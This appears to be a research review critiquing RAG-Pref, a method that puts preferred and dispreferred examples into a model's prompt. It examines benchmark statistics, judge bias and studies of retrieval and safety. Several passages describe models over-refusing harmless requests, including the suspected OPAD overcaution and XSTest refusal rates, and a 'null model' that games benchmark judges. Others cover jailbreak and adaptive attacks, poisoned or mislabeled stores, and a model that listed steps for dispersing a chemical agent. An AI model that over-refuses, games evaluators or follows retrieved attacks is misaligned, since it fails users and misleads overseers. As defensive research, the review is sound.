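The SimPO model scored 5.84 on MT-Bench with and without RAG-Pref, although Halloran states that the method improves every model on every task. Halloran's headline figure, an average improvement of 24.4% over no retrieval, is the mean of 15 percentage changes, which average about 35% for the two AlpacaEval measures and 3% for MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval starting scores were low, so the 35% increase amounts to about five percentage points.

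RAG-Pref beat good-only retrieval in all 15 comparisons, which is the best evidence from these benchmarks for its fuller prompt. However, its prompt contained sixteen retrieved items while the good-only prompt contained eight, and Halloran did not run the controls that would separate the effect of bad examples from that of more text. In the divergence estimates for the same benchmarks, adding bad examples barely changed how far the models moved from their ordinary predictions. This change was largest for SimPO, which also gained most from the switch to RAG-Pref, but on AlpacaEval 2 it was smallest for DPO, which gained nearly as much.

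Retrieval helped the SFT model least, adding only 0.3 points to its length-controlled win rate, compared with an average of 7.1 points for the four models with preference training. This result fits better than the refusal results with Halloran's idea that retrieval reminds a model of its training, since only those four had trained on UltraFeedback preferences. They may also be better at using examples. Neither explanation accounts for why the RTO model, one of the four, gained only 1.3 points.

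### How certain the scores are

Halloran reports no error bars, repeated runs or human ratings. For a raw win rate of 20% on 805 requests, the standard error is at most 1.4 percentage points. Switching from good-only retrieval to RAG-Pref raised the raw win rate by 0.5 to 3.5 points, so chance could explain several of the individual gains. The error in each difference may be smaller than the standard error suggests, because both methods answered the same requests. All five models improved, which is some evidence that the gains are not due to chance alone. But the models came from one starting model and shared the same requests and store, so they are not five independent tests.

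MT-Bench is much less sensitive than length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. It has 160 prompts, so RAG-Pref's average lead of 0.07 over good-only retrieval is equivalent to about eleven answers each scoring one point higher. LMSYS (2024) compared how well several benchmarks distinguish between 20 leading models. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the model pairs with 95% confidence, while length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%.

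A further reason for caution is that Halloran's scores without retrieval differ from those in *DPO Meets PPO* for what appear to be the same models. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model | No retrieval, *DPO Meets PPO* | No retrieval, Halloran | RAG-Pref, Halloran |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.22% | 14.17% | 14.48% |
| DPO | 17.40% | 14.46% | 24.82% |
| PPO | 19.47% | 18.30% | 28.59% |
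| SimPO | 25.46% | 16.85% | 23.18% |
| RTO | 27.00% | 36.17% | 37.45% |

The scores for SimPO and RTO differ by about nine points in opposite directions, which is more than RAG-Pref's average gain. Even with RAG-Pref, the SimPO model scored lower than its developers had reported without retrieval. Part of SimPO's apparent improvement may therefore be a recovery from an unusually low starting score.

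When generating responses, Halloran always chose the most likely token, while the other researchers allowed some randomness. The judge was probably different too. Nineteen of Halloran's twenty raw win rates, including those for OPAD, correspond to a whole or half number of wins out of 805. For example, the SFT model's 9.44% is 76 wins. The standard judge gives probabilities, which would rarely add up to such round numbers, so Halloran's judge seems to have picked a winner or declared a tie each time, with ties counting as half a win.

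This means that Halloran's scores shouldn't be compared with other published results, and that ordinary choices about how to run the test could considerably change the size of the gain. It doesn't make Halloran's own comparisons unfair, provided that every method had the same judge and settings.

### What pleases the judge

A higher score may reflect a feature the judge favours rather than a better answer. Length is the most obvious such feature, but it can't explain the largest gains. RAG-Pref raised the PPO model's raw win rate by 4.4 points and its length-controlled win rate by 10.3, so its answers were probably shorter with retrieval. The DPO model showed a similar pattern. The SFT model's raw gain of 1.4 points, by contrast, shrank to 0.3 when length was controlled for.

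The correction can be unreliable because, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, it needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. If the retrieved examples made nearly all of the PPO model's answers short, there would be little evidence of how longer ones would have done. The raw gain of 4.4 points may then be more reliable than the corrected gain of 10.3.

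The models may also have learned to write responses that GPT-4 rates highly. UltraFeedback's responses came from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 itself, and GPT-4 rated them. The preferred responses in the store are therefore ones that GPT-4 rated highly, including some it wrote. If the benchmark judge is from the same family, retrieval gives the model under test examples of what the judge tends to score highly.

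*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in training. In its experiments, LLM judges favoured models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. The benchmark's own website, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, also warns of this. RAG-Pref puts such text in the prompt instead of training on it, but the effect could be the same. Training had already exposed the four preference-trained models to GPT-4's ratings, so their scores without retrieval may include some of this advantage.

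Dubois and colleagues' results show roughly how much a judge can favour its own answers. They used Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, as an alternative judge to GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus's answers had a win rate of 40.4% when GPT-4 Turbo judged them and 43.3% when Claude 3 Opus did. Claude 3 Opus also rated three other models 3 to 10 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the order of the models stayed the same. A bias of a few points matters little when the models differ greatly in quality, but it is as large as RAG-Pref's lead over good-only retrieval.

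Imitating GPT-4 could still improve the answers. In the earlier experiments with good examples, weaker models did much better when a stronger model had written the examples, and a user may well prefer the result. The benchmark scores can't distinguish better answers from answers that merely suit the judge. Halloran could test this by removing GPT-4's responses from the store, using a judge from another company, or asking people to compare a few hundred answers.

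*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that answers every request with the same reply, designed to fool the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, both far above those of any of Halloran's models. Nothing suggests that RAG-Pref's answers do anything similar, but the result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Anyone relying on these benchmarks should therefore also read a sample of the answers.

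### OPAD's collapse

Halloran also ran OPAD, the method that amplifies a written principle at every token. It lowered every score:

| Model | Raw win rate, nothing added | Raw win rate, OPAD | MT-Bench, nothing added | MT-Bench, OPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.44% | 0.99% | 5.74 | 3.58 |
| DPO | 12.86% | 5.59% | 6.00 | 4.05 |
| PPO | 14.66% | 7.95% | 6.22 | 5.14 |
| SimPO | 10.56% | 7.95% | 5.84 | 3.16 |
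| RTO | 31.30% | 9.62% | 6.54 | 4.58 |

With OPAD, the SFT model won eight of 805 comparisons, while the same model without it won 76. Halloran reports that RAG-Pref's scores were on average 228.4% higher than OPAD's. More than a quarter of that figure comes from the SFT model's raw win rate, where the difference between OPAD's 0.99% and RAG-Pref's 10.87% counts as an improvement of almost 1,000%. Without that result, the average would be about 173%. It would still mostly reflect how badly OPAD did, since the unmodified models also beat OPAD every time.

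Zhu and colleagues had found that OPAD improved answers. They used neither of Halloran's benchmarks, but one of their tests used 400 conversations from HH-RLHF, which cover both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answers with OPAD to the model's ordinary answers in 41.5% of cases for Vicuna-7B and 42.0% for Mistral-7B. It preferred the ordinary answers in 29.3% and 22.3% of cases, respectively, and the rest were ties.

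Of the models tested with OPAD, the closest match to Halloran's was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. On the same conversations, with a Llama model as judge, OPAD won 16.5% of comparisons and lost 13.3%, a difference of 13 conversations in 400 that could easily be chance. The gains were much larger when the model had to play a role, such as a poet or a talk show host, with 72.5% wins and 12.0% losses. These results suggest that OPAD would make little difference to Halloran's preference-trained models, and they give no reason to expect a collapse.

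Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' HH-RLHF test, the principle given to the model was to avoid factual errors, withhold answers that raise security concerns, stay on topic and add background information. The judge's instructions listed nearly identical criteria. OPAD therefore had an advantage that it lacks on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge doesn't use that principle.

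The choice of $\beta$ may also matter, because a low value can promote very rare tokens, and a few of these can ruin an answer. Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 0.6 with or without the principle, while a very rare token has a probability of 0.001 with it and 0.00001 without it. The ratio for the rare token is 100. With $\beta$ at 1, the rare token's score is 0.1, below the sensible word's 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.5, OPAD squares the ratio, which raises the rare token's score to 10, while the sensible word's score stays at 0.6.

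Zhu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 1 for general conversation and 2 for roles. When they tried 0.5 on the roles, OPAD won 39.0% of comparisons and lost 48.8%. Halloran doesn't report the value used on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Even the result at 0.5 was far better than the eight wins in 805 on AlpacaEval 2, although there OPAD was compared with much stronger answers, from GPT-4 Turbo.

Excessive caution is another possible cause. If Halloran used the same principle for conversation as for the agents, amplifying the principle's security advice could have made the models refuse harmless requests or lecture the user. That would raise refusal rates on attacks and lower conversation scores, which is what happened. A software bug is also possible, since Halloran had rewritten OPAD's code to process several requests at once and never got the method to work with Gemma. Reading a few dozen of OPAD's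 answers should show which explanation is right, because broken text, refusals and dull answers look different.

Until someone explains the collapse, the 228% figure is not good evidence for RAG-Pref. The comparisons with no retrieval and with good-only retrieval are more informative, because they don't depend on whether OPAD was working properly.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, putting five examples in the prompt apparently made a preference-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worse. OPAD beat the model's answers with those examples by 45.5% to 10.5%, but was almost level with its ordinary answers. Halloran's good-only retrieval instead raised the scores of preference-trained models in 11 of 12 comparisons, possibly because the program chose examples to suit each request.

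### The benchmarks and models in 2026

Researchers can no longer repeat these tests with the standard judge. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on 26 March 2026 the company shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo that serves as AlpacaEval 2's judge and baseline. It scheduled the 2023 version of GPT-4, the usual judge for MT-Bench, for shutdown on 23 October. Researchers can still use the baseline's stored answers with another judge, but the scores won't be comparable with older ones. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, reports that the benchmark's developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025 and last updated the official leaderboard in December 2024.

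Halloran's models were also well behind the best small models of that time. On the leaderboard, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 has a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, about twice that of Halloran's best model with RAG-Pref. The judges may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model that already writes answers the judge rates highly has less to gain from imitating UltraFeedback, so the improvements may not carry over to stronger models.

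Scoring the existing answers again with judges from several companies would show whether the small lead over good-only retrieval depends on the judge. This would be fairly cheap. In 2024, LMSYS put the cost of judging one model on AlpacaEval 2 at about $10, so judging all five models under the three prompts would cost about $150 per judge.

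## Tests of what retrieved text does to a model's safety

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the retrieved text is harmless. The main evidence comes from *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), which tested ordinary factual retrieval.

The researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets, covering 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. For each question, they used BM25 to search about 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia and added the top five to the prompt, with an instruction to use only those paragraphs. They used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers, and used it together with Llama-3-70B to judge the paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

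| Model | No retrieval | Five harmless paragraphs | At least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
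| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Retrieval raised Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%, although only 5.3% of the searches returned a harmful paragraph. The model gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it. With retrieval, 82% of its unsafe answers followed harmless paragraphs. On the questions that returned harmless paragraphs, its unsafe rate was 7.9%. Without retrieval, its rate on those questions would have been only 0.32% even if they had accounted for all of its unsafe answers, so a difference in the questions can't explain the increase.

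Gemma-7B seems unaffected by harmless paragraphs because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

### Two explanations

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless paragraphs. Some models had put the information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others had added dangerous details from their own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a relevant, harmless passage makes the topic look acceptable, and that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising documents.

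Halloran cites their result to support the theorem on contrastive information, but says the models became less safe because they copied attacks that were retrieved without matching refusals.

The data don't support Halloran's explanation. Wikipedia paragraphs are not examples of an assistant carrying out attacks, and nearly all of the retrieved sets were harmless. The explanation also seems inconsistent with Halloran's own definition of standard retrieval, which returns only preferred items and so shouldn't return attacks. In the agent tests, two models refused less often with good-only retrieval, which probably drew on a store of benign requests. That is closer to what An and colleagues describe, since harmless text on a similar subject seems to have made a harmful request look normal.

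Their explanation is also a conjecture, because the prompts with retrieval differed from the others in both instruction and content. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these factors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions whose harmful answers appear in Wikipedia, then gave 346 of them to five open models. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents.

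Of the documents tested, those containing the answer led every model to give harmful responses most often, and random ones least often. A longer prompt alone is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. Harmless documents on the same topic clearly increased harmful responses only from Qwen-2.5-7B. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, this model refused when it had no documents, but with on-topic documents it noted that they lacked the answer and then listed steps anyway. The rate of harmful responses rose slightly for Phi-4 and stayed at or below its original level for three of the other models.

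The two studies may disagree about harmless text because they tested different kinds of request. An and colleagues included requests to write harmful content and requests for specialised advice, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out. A model can turn a passage on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial, as one did in An and colleagues' tests, but it can't extract a specific fact from a passage that lacks it. Their explanation probably holds for some models and some kinds of request.

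The dispreferred side of a preference store contains harmful material by design. For a disguised attack on an agent, the nearest dispreferred item may be a list of tool calls that carries out a very similar attack. Such an item resembles the documents that did the most damage in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, except that the prompt labels it as something to avoid. RAG-Pref still raised the refusal rates of all five agent models, so the label can work, but this result doesn't establish how far a developer can rely on it.

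### Copying a labelled bad example

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether labels prevent copying. They put the same eight pieces of reckless financial advice in Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt, presented in several different ways, then asked it 64 questions, twice each, from a general test of misaligned behaviour. A Claude model judged whether the replies were misaligned, as reckless advice about loneliness would be.

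| Presentation of the harmful advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers for the model to continue | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The label removed the effect, which is encouraging for RAG-Pref. But this comparison used one model and one set of advice, and zero out of 128 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It also measured whether bad behaviour spread to other questions, whereas the greater danger in a preference store is that a model copies a bad example when the user asks for nearly the same thing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 were no more misaligned after unlabelled demonstrations than after documents, so the risk varies a lot between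 models.

Models readily copy mistakes that aren't labelled as mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that insecure surrounding code led agents to write new code with similar flaws. In C and C++ projects, results differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surrounding code.

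Negative instructions can also backfire. According to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), telling a model not to use a particular word sometimes makes that word more likely. Warning labels seem to work even less well in training. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), models fine-tuned on insecure code marked "do not use" produced insecure code about as often as models trained on it without the warning. Developers who later train on a preference store should therefore use a method such as DPO rather than treat the labelled prompts as ordinary training text.

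A more cautious design would keep bad examples out of the prompt. Liang and colleagues did this in their reasoning experiments by using a wrong solution only to search for a correct one. A safety system could likewise search known attacks and return only the refusals attached to them. The model would then have nothing harmful to copy, but it would lose whatever it might learn from comparing good and bad responses.

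### Wrong and conflicting labels

If a harmful response is among the preferred ones, RAG-Pref prompts the model to follow it as closely as possible. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is much worse than just showing the model the response. They built a store with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for extreme sports.

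When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers to related finance questions and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. With an instruction to continue the pattern in the same documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. A carefully checked preference store should contain far fewer errors, but RAG-Pref attaches a similar instruction to its preferred examples.

Liu and colleagues also found a strong defence against such instructions when they appear in the user's message. In each of four tests, a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned replies from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105. A preference store can't use this defence for its preferred responses, because the method depends on the model following those examples.

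Even a small error rate can affect many prompts. If a fraction $e$ of preferred items is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ retrieved items is wrong is

$$1 - (1-e)^k .$$

If 5% of the examples are mislabeled and the errors are independent, the chance of retrieving at least one mislabeled example is about 10% for $k = 2$ and 34% for $k = 8$. A single error matters more when $k$ is 2, since it makes up half of the examples the model is given to follow. Real errors probably cluster, because an annotator who misunderstands one kind of request will mislabel many similar ones. Most prompts would then retrieve no errors, while a few kinds of request would retrieve almost only mislabeled examples.

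Research on agents that store their own experience shows how such errors arise and spread. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that misread why they failed and saved the wrong lesson as a rule for later tasks. Stronger models generally made fewer of these errors. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did best with records of both successes and failures. The regression rate, which measures the damage done by memory, was highest when agents stored nothing but short lessons from failures, at 9.3% and 9.4% on two sets of tasks.

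Examples can also conflict even when no label is plainly wrong, as with Han's request for a brutal roast. Halloran did not test RAG-Pref with wrong or conflicting labels. A developer could easily do so by mislabeling a known share of the examples and measuring refusals again.

### Requests unlike anything in the store

RAG-Pref retrieves the nearest items however distant they are, so the model may receive unrelated examples with a request for a new kind of attack.

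In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, random documents made every model safer, partly because models responded that the documents lacked the answer. For example, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents as harmful when it had no documents, but when given documents about gardening, it responded only that they didn't mention the subject. RAG-Pref doesn't restrict the model to facts in the retrieved text, so it would gain little from this kind of refusal.

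Unrelated examples can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues found with sentiment labels that correct examples of the wrong kind can leave a model less accurate than no examples. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to a safety store with poor coverage. They added the same three refusals to every prompt, then used six standard methods of getting around a model's safety training.

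The effect of the refusals depended on the system prompt. When the prompt described Qwen-7B-Chat as a safe assistant, the refusals raised the share of safe responses from 94.6% to 99.1%. When it described safe answering as the model's task, they lowered the share from 96.5% to 82.9%. Three harmless examples, such as a question about the capital of France, lowered it further, to 75.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B became less safe with either system prompt.

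Averaged over all five models and four benchmarks, the refusals lowered safety by 0.9 points with the first system prompt and 4.0 with the second. Results varied widely, and Wang and colleagues emphasise the gains with the first prompt. RAG-Pref's instruction is more like the second prompt because it describes a task. Retrieved refusals should be more relevant than fixed ones, but a developer can't assume that a loosely related refusal will help.

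One remedy is to set a maximum distance between a request and the stored examples, beyond which the program uses a general safety rule instead of the examples. Choosing this distance would require test requests that differ clearly from the stored ones.

Wording an attack so that it retrieves unhelpful examples may be difficult. An and colleagues used automated methods to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it was running without retrieval. Most of these attacks failed once retrieval was turned on. Attacks optimised with retrieved documents in the prompt worked better, but adding the string changed which documents the search returned, which made the attacks less effective. Nobody appears to have tested RAG-Pref against such adaptive attacks.

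### False refusals

Evaluations of a defence that retrieves both safe and unsafe cases should measure its false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. Halloran's agent experiments do not include a demanding test of this.

Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals, and report refusal rates from 34.5% to 83.4% for five models. The requests were wrapped in the same tricks as the attacks, so these aren't false-refusal rates in the ordinary sense. The researchers give only one rate per model, so the figures don't show whether adding examples made the models refuse more.

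### Editing the store

Anyone who can write to the store can change the model's behaviour, but the developer can also find and remove bad entries without retraining.

The best evidence on controlling what enters a store comes from agents' memories. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), agents tended to repeat what they had done in similar stored cases, so a wrong record led to further errors, which the agent might then store too. On a driving task, adding every record or checking records only loosely made the problem worse over time. With strict checks, the agent started more slowly, but after about 2,000 tasks it overtook a version that retrieved only error-free records. This supports checking entries before storing them. Halloran did not test tampering with a preference store or repairing one.

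Deleting the entry that caused a bad answer may not fix the problem, because the next-nearest entry takes its place and may be a near-copy with the same fault. The developer should therefore rerun the request, along with some similar ones, after each deletion.

Reading entries one at a time will also miss some problems. The paragraphs An and colleagues used were harmless and would have passed an ordinary inspection, yet they made most of the models less safe. To find such effects, a developer has to test the model on whole prompts that include the examples the search returns.
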